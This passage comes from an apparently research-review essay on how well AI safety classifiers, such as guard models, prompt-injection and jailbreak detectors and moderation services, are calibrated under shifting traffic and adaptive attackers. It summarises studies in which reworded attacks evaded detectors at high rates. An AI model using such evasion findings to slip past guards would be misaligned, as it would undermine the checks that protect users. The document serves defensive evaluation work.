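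LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven data sets was 0.0875, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 was second with 0.0951, and WildGuard third with 0.1091. One data set, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts, so the ECE there mostly reflects false alarms. Without PHTest, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest average, 0.077, and WildGuard moves up to second with 0.088. The paper compares LLaDA-Guard's new scoring method with an ordinary verdict from the same weights only by F1 and AUPRC, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the method.

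NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same average ECE (0.126 and 0.127), but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood is more than three times as high (1.69 against 0.50). Negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, so Llama Guard 4 probably makes more of them, a difference that average ECE does not capture. These mistakes include harmful items with scores close to zero, which would matter most to an operator with a low threshold.

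Two of the guards appear in both Liu and colleagues' audit and this one, with three of the same prompt benchmarks:

| Guard | Benchmark | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| Llama Guard 3 | ToxicChat | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 |
| WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | 0.338 | 0.206 |
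| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 0.198 | 0.080 |
| WildGuard | XSTest | 0.050 | 0.033 |

The second audit's figures are lower every time, often by about half. The difference could come from the prompt template, the handling of labels, the bins or the numerical precision, and it is larger than the gaps between most guards within either audit. A developer who reports an ECE of 0.09 for a new guard can't claim an improvement over a published 0.14 without running both guards in the same setup.

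*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* presents ResponseGuard, a small guard model for text and images. The model compares a summary of the conversation with two learned reference points for "safe" and four for "harmful". This design keeps its logits between −10 and 10, so it can't output a score below about 0.00005. Its ECE is 4.3%, which temperature scaling with a single temperature lowers to 1.5%. Its error rate is 17.2% across all verdicts, and 5.5% on those it keeps if it refers the less confident half elsewhere.

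The same paper tests GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the reasoning guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. At a false-positive limit of 1%, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall, probably because so many scores are tied. If more than 1% of harmless items score 1, no threshold can separate them from the harmful items that also score 1, so staying within the limit means missing nearly all of those harmful items. Temperature scaling can't separate tied scores either.

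Averaging over several written arguments helped Meta's moderation models but might not help the reasoning guard much. When ResponseGuard's developer resampled the guard's arguments, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, so most averages would stay at 0 or 1.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a different probability, the chance that a chatbot's unfinished answer will be unsafe once complete. Its guard model uses the first few steps of the answer, including the probabilities of words that the chatbot didn't choose. For training, the chatbot continues from the same point 16 times, and the target is the share of continuations that a judge model labels unsafe.

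ProbGuard's developers also measure ECE against that share, so no person labels the test items. After ten steps, ProbGuard's ECE was between 0.007 and 0.099 across nine combinations of three chatbots and three data sets. In eight of the nine, it had the lowest ECE of the 14 methods compared, which included ordinary guards such as Llama Guard 3. The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict this judge's verdicts on unfinished answers, while an ordinary guard classifies only the text it has been given.

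A low ECE here means that the guard agrees with the judge, including when the judge is wrong. On one test set, the judge wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe. If that rate applies everywhere, a point from which every continuation is safe would still get an average target of about 0.06. A guard that had learned its targets perfectly would output about 0.06 there, so an operator with a threshold of 0.05 would stop every answer.

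### Category scores

All of these audits treat harm as one yes-or-no question. A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no study that tests a guard's category scores for class-wise calibration or applies the kernel test of Widmann and colleagues to them.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for testing only "safe" against "unsafe". Guards and data sets use different lists of harms, which makes the categories hard to compare, and most guards assign a category only after classifying an item as unsafe. They left out ShieldGemma, which gives a separate score for each policy, because it checks only one policy at a time.

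A guard model can be well calibrated on whether a text is unsafe but poorly calibrated on which category of harm it belongs to. Suppose a guard gives each text in a group a 0.4 probability of being unsafe, and 40% of them are. It also gives a 0.9 probability that an unsafe text in the group is hate, so its hate score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If only half of the unsafe texts are hate, the true rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. An audit that checks only "safe" against "unsafe" would not detect this error.

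*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that give seven separate category scores, each with its own threshold. The paper evaluates the categories by F1 at a threshold of 0.5, so its results don't show whether the scores are calibrated.

There is good reason to expect that they aren't. To help with rare categories, Cruz Filho and colleagues gave the positive examples of each category extra weight in training. The weight is the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, up to a limit of 12. Self-harm has about 1,300 examples among 97,000 prompts, which gives a weight w of about 8.6. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly outputs

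s = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

instead of the true probability p. An item with a 2% chance of being about self-harm would get a score of 0.15. The weights are still useful for decisions at 0.5, since they have the same effect as lowering the threshold to about 0.10 on unweighted scores. In a test with one small network, removing them cut the F1 for self-harm from 0.57 to 0.20. But anyone who read the weighted scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the amount of self-harm.

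Their data also provide little evidence about overlapping harms, because only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe items in the main training set have two categories, and no item in the test set does.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tests classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations. It reports ECE for all harms together and finds the classifiers reasonably well calibrated, but it gives only accuracy for each type of harm. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) divides online comments by the identity group they mention. It uses a single toxicity label, which makes it closer to multicalibration than to a test of several harms. Some groups are very small, with 83 test comments mentioning Jewish people and 129 mentioning gay or lesbian people.

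Outside moderation, *Labels in Extremes* (2024) studies classifiers with very large numbers of possible labels. On a collection of EU legal texts, the ECE was 0.05 averaged over all labels but 9.25 for the five highest-scoring labels of each text. Most labels don't apply to most texts, so their scores are correctly close to zero and pull the average down. The paper also shows that the highest score can be miscalibrated even if each label is calibrated by itself. ShieldGemma's overall score is the highest of its category scores, so it could have the same problem.

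Some of the data for a multi-category audit already exist. The OpenAI Moderation set has yes-or-no labels for eight categories, and BeaverTails sorts harmful responses into 14 categories. A researcher could run ShieldGemma once per policy on the BeaverTails test split, which has about 33,400 prompt-response pairs, and match its four policies to the closest categories. These data would be enough to draw a reliability diagram for each category and run a kernel test on all four together. However, more than half of the responses in Liu and colleagues' sample from BeaverTails are harmful, so the result would provide little evidence about scores near 0.05 in ordinary traffic.

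## Experiments with changed attacks and changed traffic

Calibration depends on the texts being scored as much as on the classifier. A classifier can be calibrated on a benchmark and badly miscalibrated on a company's traffic, even though it gives any particular text the same score in both places.

Medicine has good long-term records of this. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers followed it over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average prediction was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so monitoring only the ranking would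 have missed the growing overestimate. Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study a snapshot of one setting at one time.

### Correcting for a new base rate

The simplest change is in how common harm is. Let π be the base rate in the test data and π′ the base rate in live traffic. Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) for an item with score s:

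odds = π / (1 − π) × L(s)

L(s) is how many times more often harmful items get this score than harmless ones do. If L(s) is the same in live traffic, only the first factor changes, so

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a guard's score of 0.9 is calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are harmful. The score corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the benchmark's base-rate odds are 1. In traffic where 0.5% of items are harmful, the base-rate odds are 0.005/0.995, or 0.00503. The new odds for the same score are 9 × 0.00503 = 0.045, a probability of about 4.3%.

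The correction subtracts the same number from every logit, here 5.3, so it keeps the scores in the same order but changes which items an operator should block. A threshold of 0.05 on the corrected scores is equivalent to about 0.91 on the uncorrected scores. Applying 0.05 to the uncorrected scores would block items with a chance of being harmful as low as 1 in 3,800.

Differences this large between benchmarks and traffic are realistic. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 data sets of prompts, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that base rate, a score of 0.9 from a classifier calibrated on a balanced benchmark would correspond to a probability of about 0.45%.

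The correction requires the distribution of scores to stay the same among harmful items and among harmless items. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) studies a slightly stronger condition called label shift, in which the distribution of the items themselves stays the same within each class. Its motivating example is a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same.

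With many harm categories, the condition can fail for one category because another has changed. For example, the items without hate include posts about self-harm. If these posts become more common and the guard tends to give them slightly raised hate scores, the scores of non-hateful items shift even though nothing about hate has changed.

The condition also fails when the harm takes a new form. *MASH-Bench* (2026) studied classifiers that rate the risk of mass shootings, and applied the correction to a new source of data using that source's true base rates. The classifiers still identified none of the cases in the highest risk class, because their probabilities contained no useful information to rescale.

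Operators seldom know the new base rate, but they can estimate it from unlabelled traffic. Lipton and colleagues use the classifier's known error rates. With two classes, the share of traffic that the guard flags is

π′ × (share of harmful items flagged) + (1 − π′) × (share of harmless items flagged)

Suppose a guard flags 80% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones. If it flags 2.39% of traffic, the base rate π′ is 0.5%. This method works even for uncalibrated scores, but it is fragile when harm is rare. If the share of harmless items flagged rises unnoticed to 2.5%, the guard will flag 2.89% of the same traffic, and the estimated base rate will jump to 1.1%.

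Another method, expectation–maximisation, alternates between correcting the scores and re-estimating the base rate from them. It is guaranteed to find the correct base rate only if the classifier was fully calibrated to begin with, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested the method on Jev, a commercial classifier, by resampling test data to change how common each class was. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev had an ECE of 0.279 before any shift. The method lowered its ECE under shift by only 0.018, and recalibrating on labelled data lowered it far more.

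### When the attacks change

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to redirect an AI model from its task, often from inside a document that the model has to read. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, then kept that threshold for the other test sets. The shares of attacks missed were:

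| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Instructions in documents, harmful content | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Instructions in documents, changed task | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The numbers 86M and 22M are model sizes in parameters. Miss rates were already high on the original benchmark, so the shift to new data explains only part of the failures. False-positive rates also changed, and ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents against a target of 1%.

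On the documents with harmful instructions, the 86M detector had an ECE of only 0.062. When Biswas computed the error on the attacks alone, comparing each attack's score with 1, it was 0.907. The ECE is much lower because the set has only 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. An error of 0.907 on 60 of 838 documents contributes 0.065 to the average over the whole set, which is about the same as the ECE. The low ECE is little evidence of quality, because a program that gave every document a score of 0 would have an ECE of 0.072.

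Biswas states a general proposition that limits how much missed attacks can add to the ECE. Suppose a detector gives m attacks a score of at most e, where e is close to zero, and the test set has N items. Those attacks can add at most m/N to the ECE, because changing one label changes the ECE by at most 1/N. Ten confidently missed attacks among 10,000 items therefore add at most 0.001. Adding harmless items to the test set shrinks this contribution toward zero, but the detector still confidently misses the same ten attacks. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier rare-harm example, where the ECE was 0.009.

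### Are the misses really overconfident?

Biswas also reports severity, the average of 1 − score over the missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses, and Biswas concludes that the detectors miss attacks "with near-certainty".

Most of that result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. Severity therefore could not have been lower than 0.972 for any detector, or 0.996 for the 86M one. Biswas acknowledges this floor and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was well below the threshold, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Still, severity can't be used to compare these detectors with one that has a threshold of 0.5.

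The error on attacks alone has a different flaw, which is that a calibrated but unsure classifier does badly on it. Classifier B, with its constant score of 0.10, has an error of 0.90 on the harmful items. Similarly, a classifier that gave every document in Biswas's set a score of 0.072 would have an ECE of 0, but its error on attacks alone would be 0.928, slightly worse than the 86M detector's 0.907. The detector's error is therefore evidence that it gives most attacks low scores, but not that those scores are miscalibrated.

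The published counts allow a more direct check. The 22M detector had an ECE of 0.066 on the same set of documents and a threshold of 0.021. It passed 757 of the harmless documents and 54 of the 60 attacks, so 811 items scored below 0.021. If those scores were calibrated, we would expect at most 811 × 0.021, or about 17, of these items to be attacks, but 54 were. If the items were independent, the chance of so many would be less than one in ten billion.

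So a test can clearly reject calibration even when the ECE looks small. The 86M detector fails the same check. Among the 678 items it passed, 13 were attacks, but at most about 3 would be expected if it were calibrated.

The p-value can't be taken literally because the items are not independent. Biswas made the attacks by inserting instructions into documents from the same pool as the harmless ones. As a result, many items share a host document. Still, the excess for the 22M detector is about nine standard errors, and it would be almost three standard errors even if the dependence made the variance ten times as large.

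The result also depends on the share of attacks Biswas chose for the set. Suppose only 2% of documents contained attacks and the scores within each class stayed the same. Attacks would then make up 1.9% of the documents the detector passed, below the limit of 2.1%. The check would therefore not reveal a problem, even though the detector would still miss 90% of the attacks.

### When harmless traffic changes

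Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, changed the harmless prompts instead. They tested five jailbreak detectors on four language models. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the language model, and the fifth measures how unusual a prompt's wording is. For each of the 20 combinations of detector and model, they used 200 curated instructions to set a threshold that should flag 5% of harmless prompts.

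On WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 cases and reached 29% in one. A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, and Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could push a rate up to about 9%. Chance could therefore explain the one rate of 5.2%, but most of the rates were above 9%. When the researchers set one detector's thresholds on equally small samples of real users' prompts, its false-positive rates were lower, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

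The earlier argument for tuned thresholds holds only if the labelled data resemble the traffic, and curated prompts apparently do not. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates back to about 5% but also lowered detection. For one detector on Llama-2, average detection across 12 jailbreak families fell from 95% to 71%. The old threshold had caught more attacks partly because it flagged about a fifth of harmless prompts.

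These averages hid large gaps. At the new thresholds, 11 of 16 combinations had at least one family of attacks with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Detection of one family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The scores of those attacks were bunched just below the threshold, so a small error in setting it was enough to miss most of them.

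A classifier's scores can also change while traffic stays the same. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that take the internal activations of the chatbot they protect as input, so updating the chatbot changes their input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed through public model updates, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so a team that re-tested only the ranking would have missed the changes in false-positive rate.

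### What periodic re-testing can repair

A misplaced threshold is the easiest fault to repair. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated models and reset the thresholds, which returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels. Stored prompts are enough after a model update, but after a change in traffic the team needs recent prompts that someone has confirmed are harmless.

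Fresh labels can also be used to correct the scores, for example by temperature scaling or isotonic regression, though rare harms again require many labels.

Neither repair works if the guard no longer ranks harmful items above harmless ones. Biswas reset the thresholds using the harmless documents, and the three detectors still missed between 68% and 100% of the attacks in documents. A general-purpose language model used as a detector was easier to repair. At its original threshold, it missed 81% of the attacks that changed the task, but its AUROC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Lowering its threshold could therefore catch more attacks within the 1% limit.

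When attacks change slowly, regular retraining can keep up. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled ten months of dated jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining weekly on the detector's own verdicts cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues found that this fails for completely new kinds of attack, because a detector that labels an attack as harmless is then trained on that wrong label.

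Human review can find such attacks, but slowly. Suppose a new attack makes up 1 in 10,000 of the messages that a guard passes, and reviewers check 1,000 random passed messages every week. The chance of seeing the attack in a given week is 9.5%, so reviewers would take about ten weeks on average to find the first example.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), on phishing detection, notes that if a threshold guarantees a false-positive rate of at most α on old legitimate traffic, the rate on new legitimate traffic is at most α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability of any set of items in the old traffic and its probability in the new. If α is 1% and ε is 5%, the guaranteed maximum rises to 6%. Nobody can measure ε for next month's traffic, and the paper says that monitoring can give a warning but does not restore the guarantee under arbitrary shift.

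### Attackers who adapt

Statistical guarantees about missed attacks usually depend on future attacks being random draws from the same source as the test sample. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. Their method picks instructions for a language model that acts as a guard, and certifies with high probability that it will miss no more than a chosen share of attacks. The certificate holds if the attacks in the sample and those the guard later faces are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

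Attackers who adapt violate this assumption, because their next attack depends on what the guard blocked. Suppose 100,000 messages have a score of 0.01 and 1,000 of them are harmful, so that score is calibrated. Another 500 harmful messages score 0.9, and the operator blocks them. If their senders reword them until they score 0.01, the low-scoring group has 1,500 harmful messages out of 100,500, or 1.5%. The overall base rate has not changed, so the base-rate correction does nothing. The operator could find the error by testing again, but if it then lowers its threshold, the senders can reword them again.

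In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use the term performativity for cases like this, where predictions that guide decisions influence the outcomes they were meant to predict. A model is stable in their sense only if it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on its predictions, rather than against past outcomes. A moderation team can't observe those outcomes until it has deployed the guard and attackers have responded.

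Theorists have studied the most extreme version as a game in which, each round, a forecaster announces a probability and an adversary picks the outcome. If the adversary sees the forecast first, it can choose "harmless" whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more and "harmful" otherwise, which makes every forecast wrong by at least 0.5. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, explain that in the standard game a forecaster can't guarantee calibration unless it randomises and the adversary doesn't see the random choices.

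A forecaster can do much better by choosing randomly and hiding the current choice. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that the expected total calibration error after T rounds need not grow faster than T^(2/3), according to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026). After a million rounds, that is an average error of about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. But the forecaster in this game learns the true outcome after every round, while a moderation team learns it only for the few items it reviews.

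Most experiments on guards do not test attackers who adapt to them. Piet and colleagues and Tehabsim and colleagues both assume attackers who do not tailor their prompts to the detector, and Liu and colleagues found high calibration errors on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

Biswas ran a small experiment of this kind with 91 attacks. After a program adapted the attacks to the 86M detector, the detector's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, but the share of attacks that worked on the target model fell from 39% to 15%. Testing only the original attacks would not have shown either change.

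Guarantees about false alarms probably hold longer than guarantees about missed harm, because most people who send harmless messages have no reason to manipulate their scores. Their habits still change, as the WildChat results suggest, but a team can update the guarantee with a fresh sample of messages. For missed harm, a team can certify a miss rate only for the attacks it sampled, and it should state the source and date of those attacks in the certificate.

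## What operators of live classifiers publish and measure

A company that runs a moderation service is well placed to test its calibration because it has the traffic and the reviewers. OpenAI says it has calibrated its service's scores, but its announcement, developer guide and information sheet contain no calibration results, and an outsider would find the claim hard to test.

### OpenAI's claim and its figures

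OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), writing that the scores now represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately and would be much more consistent across future models. The figures in the announcement, however, measure ranking. On an internal test in 40 languages, the new model had a higher AUPRC than its predecessor in 98% of them.

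An information sheet from June 2026, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, gives the model's AUPRC for text in 13 categories, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model in 2024. AUPRC measures how well the scores rank examples, so the table doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated. Six of the categories also accept images, but the sheet gives no results for them.

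The ranking has improved in most categories since the first version of the service. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported AUPRC for eight categories on public data. On what appears to be the same test set, the 2024 model scores higher in five of them, including graphic violence (0.82, up from 0.61), and slightly lower in the other three.

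### What an outsider would need

A service that is perfectly calibrated on its own traffic would probably look miscalibrated on that public test set, because harmful items are much more common there. Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of items in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic were harmful, compared with about 31% of the prompts in the test set. The odds of harm are therefore about 13 times as high in the test set. Suppose 10% of traffic items that score 0.10 are harmful, as they should be. If harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same in both places, about 59% of test prompts with that score would be harmful. An outsider who didn't correct for this difference would wrongly conclude that the scores were far too low.

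A fair test needs a sample of the traffic for which OpenAI calibrated the scores. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe that traffic, and Markov and colleagues could not share their production test data for privacy and legal reasons. The sample would also have to be large. In their random sample, 0.09% of items concerned self-harm and 0.03% were threatening hate, so 10,000 random items would contain about nine self-harm items and three threatening hate items. These rates are uncertain, because the random sample seems to have had about 6,000 items, and 0.03% of that is two. The paper's introduction also gives rates about half as high for both categories.

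The outsider's reviewers would also have to apply OpenAI's policy, but the published definitions are only a sentence or two long. OpenAI's annotators worked from detailed instructions with many examples and attended regular sessions on borderline cases. Under OpenAI's definitions, for example, abuse of chess players is harassment, not hate. If the reviewers counted it as hate, the hate scores would look too low.

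An operator that uses the service can test whether the scores are calibrated for its own traffic under its own policy. This test is narrower than OpenAI's claim, so a failure would not refute that claim, but the operator would know not to use the scores as probabilities.

OpenAI's flags offer little guidance on where to set a threshold. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. The film frame in OpenAI's guide scored 0.38 for graphic violence but wasn't flagged, so the cutoffs seem to differ by category. Another user in the thread complains that OpenAI doesn't publish the cutoffs. By Elkan's rule, a violence threshold of 0.35 or lower implies that a miss is at least about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, which may not suit all of the service's users.

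### Other operators, and severity

Google's Perspective API scores comments for attributes such as toxicity, insult and threat. The scores are meant to predict readers' reactions, so a toxicity score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 readers would find the comment toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the scores as based on the "perceived impact" of a text.

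Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against assuming that 80% of items with a score of 0.8 are positive. To estimate how many comments on news topics were toxic, they had crowdworkers label comments from August 2021 and fitted their own calibration curve to Perspective's scores. They estimated that in 2022, 12.9% of such comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit.

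Estimates for later weeks depend on what the analyst assumes has stayed the same. If the analyst assumes the calibration curve has, the estimate always stays within the curve's range. With a curve that runs from 2% to 70%, the analyst would report at least 2% toxic comments even in a week that had none. The base-rate correction instead assumes that the distribution of scores within each class has stayed the same. Wu and Resnick point out that this assumption amplifies small changes in the scores, and the estimate can reach 0% or 100%.

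Some services return a level instead of a number between 0 and 1. In 2025, Google's Gemini API sorted content into four levels of probability, from negligible to high, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returned levels of severity. Probability and severity are different quantities, since a text can be almost certainly a mild insult or have a 10% chance of being a serious threat. If missing an insult is as bad as a false alarm and missing a threat is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block a text with a 10% chance of being a threat but pass one with a 40% chance of being an insult.

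A severity level, such as level 4, can't be calibrated in the sense used so far because it doesn't predict a frequency. An operator would first have to estimate how often reviewers judge texts at that level to be seriously harmful. OpenAI instead gives the worst forms of some harms their own categories, such as graphic violence, so every score is still a probability.

Operators of live systems sometimes publish counts of correct alarms and missed cases. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*. Its safety classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed all 76. A check of 1,200 random sessions found no missed crises. By the earlier 3/n rule, up to 0.25% of sessions, or about 19, could still contain a missed crisis, in which case the classifiers would have missed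 about one crisis in five. These counts describe the classifiers at their thresholds and don't show whether the scores are calibrated.

### Whose verdict is the label?

For most harms, the label that a calibration test treats as fact is someone's judgement under a particular policy. Markov and colleagues call the boundaries between their categories inherently subjective, and note that a threat their policy counts as violence might be acceptable in fiction.

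Suppose a group of posts splits opinion, so that each reviewer has a 30% chance of objecting to each post. The right score depends on how the tester turns verdicts into labels:

| A post counts as harmful if | Share of posts with the label |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reviewer objects | 30% |
| At least three of five reviewers object | 16% |
| At least one of five reviewers objects | 83% |
| Most of a very large panel objects | 0% |

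If 30% of reviewers would call each post in a set harmful, a classifier that scores those posts 0.30 is calibrated both to the share of reviewers who object and to the verdict of one random reviewer. A tester who labels 100 of the posts by majority vote of five reviewers would expect 30 harmful posts and find about 16. The p-value would be about 0.001, so the tester would reject the scores, even though only the labeling rule changed.

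A different group of posts could have the same 30% rate because every reviewer objects to the same 30% of the posts and nobody objects to the rest. All the labelling rules would then give the same labels. A tester with one verdict per post can't distinguish the two groups, so an audit should get at least two verdicts on some posts.

The choice of reviewers also affects whether a classifier looks calibrated. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Perspective API's research page summarises a study that also found that raters' identity affected how they labelled comments about identity. If one group objects to 40% of a set of comments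 and everyone else to 20%, a panel drawn equally from both gives a rate of 30%, while a panel with a tenth from the first group gives 22%, so a company could make its classifier look miscalibrated by changing which reviewers it hires.

There seem to be few figures on how often human reviewers disagree within each harm category. Overall agreement rates are little help, because most items are harmless and reviewers agree on those. Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately, using 10 items that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 that the model scored above 0.5.

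### Sampling by score

Random samples contain few rare harms, so an audit can select items by score and then weight the results. Suppose a service has scored a million messages for self-harm, and reviewers label 1,000 from each of three ranges:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Harmful | Messages per labelled item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 |
| 0.05 to 0.50 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
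| Above 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 1 |

The last column is the weight, the number of messages each labelled message represents. The estimated number of harmful messages is 1 × 990 + 100 × 9 + 700 × 1 = 2,590, or 0.26% of the traffic. Without weights, the rate would seem to be 801 out of 3,000, or 27%. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about eight harmful messages, too few to learn much about high scores.

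The estimate depends heavily on the single harmful message found in the lowest range. If reviewers had found three, the estimate would be 4,570. Wu and Resnick mention two ways to divide the labels. One takes equal numbers from every score, which suits a calibration curve. The other, Neyman allocation, makes each range's share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, which gives the most precise estimate of the base rate. In the example, it would put about 2,725 of the 3,000 labels in the lowest range.

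With one category, selecting items by score doesn't change the frequency of harm at any given score, so a calibration curve with fine enough bins needs no weights. With several categories, selecting items by one category's score can distort another category's curve. In the earlier example, items with an A score of 0.2 had a true rate of 0.3 when B's score was high and 0.1 when it was low. If an audit selects for high B scores, and 80% of the sampled items with an A score of 0.2 have one, A's observed rate at that score will be 0.26 instead of 0.20. A would then fail a class-wise check that it should pass. Weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection brings the rate back to 0.20.

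Markov and colleagues chose items for OpenAI's labelled data partly by an earlier model's scores, which raised the share of self-harm content from 0.09% to 1.85%. Anyone reusing those labels to test calibration would have to know each item's chance of selection.

### Eleven therapy techniques

Hull and colleagues also built classifiers for 11 categories of chatbot behavior, such as teaching a grounding exercise or encouraging a user to seek support. One stretch of conversation could belong to several categories. Giving rare categories extra weight in training inflated the scores, as it did in Cruz Filho and colleagues' harm classifiers.

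They drew 4,549 segments by score, recorded each segment's chance of selection, and split the sample into three parts. One part served to fit an isotonic regression for each category, another to estimate error rates and the third to check the result. These are the weighted averages from the check for five of the categories:

| Category | Average raw score | After calibration | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
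| Grounding and emotion regulation | 27.8% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Support mobilisation | 34.9% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| Communication coaching | 33.8% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Experiential techniques | 37.4% | 25.0% | 15.6% |
| Cognitive reappraisal | 45.5% | 44.5% | 49.3% |

Brier scores improved in 10 of the 11 categories. However, the average prediction for experiential techniques was still 9.4 points too high, and in three categories, including cognitive reappraisal, the average moved slightly further from the observed rate. Matching the average prediction to the observed rate is also only a weak form of calibration.

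The labels apparently came from the language model that annotated the other segments in the study, so the check measures agreement with that model. On a separate set of 660 segments, agreement between two language models varied by category, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.65 for cognitive reappraisal to 0.88 for communication coaching. Three psychologists reviewed 55 excerpts, and the majority confirmed 41 of 44 positive cases and all 11 negative ones. This is encouraging, but five excerpts per category are too few to test calibration.

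### Sixteen questions about car crashes

Rafe and Das (2026) did use human labels in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*. They used Jev, the classifier that Iqbal and colleagues also tested, to answer 16 yes-or-no questions about Texas police crash reports, such as whether the report mentions alcohol or a driver going the wrong way. Three trained coders then labelled 400 of the reports.

To save work, the coders answered only the questions with a score of at least 0.05 for each report, plus three chosen at random from the rest. If 12 of a report's 16 scores were below 0.05, each of those 12 questions had a 3-in-12 chance of selection, so each selected answer counted four times. Rafe and Das then scaled the weights to match the number of scores in each range among 150,000 random reports. Because the weights were unequal, the 2,416 usable answers provided about as much information as 1,265 equally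 weighted ones.

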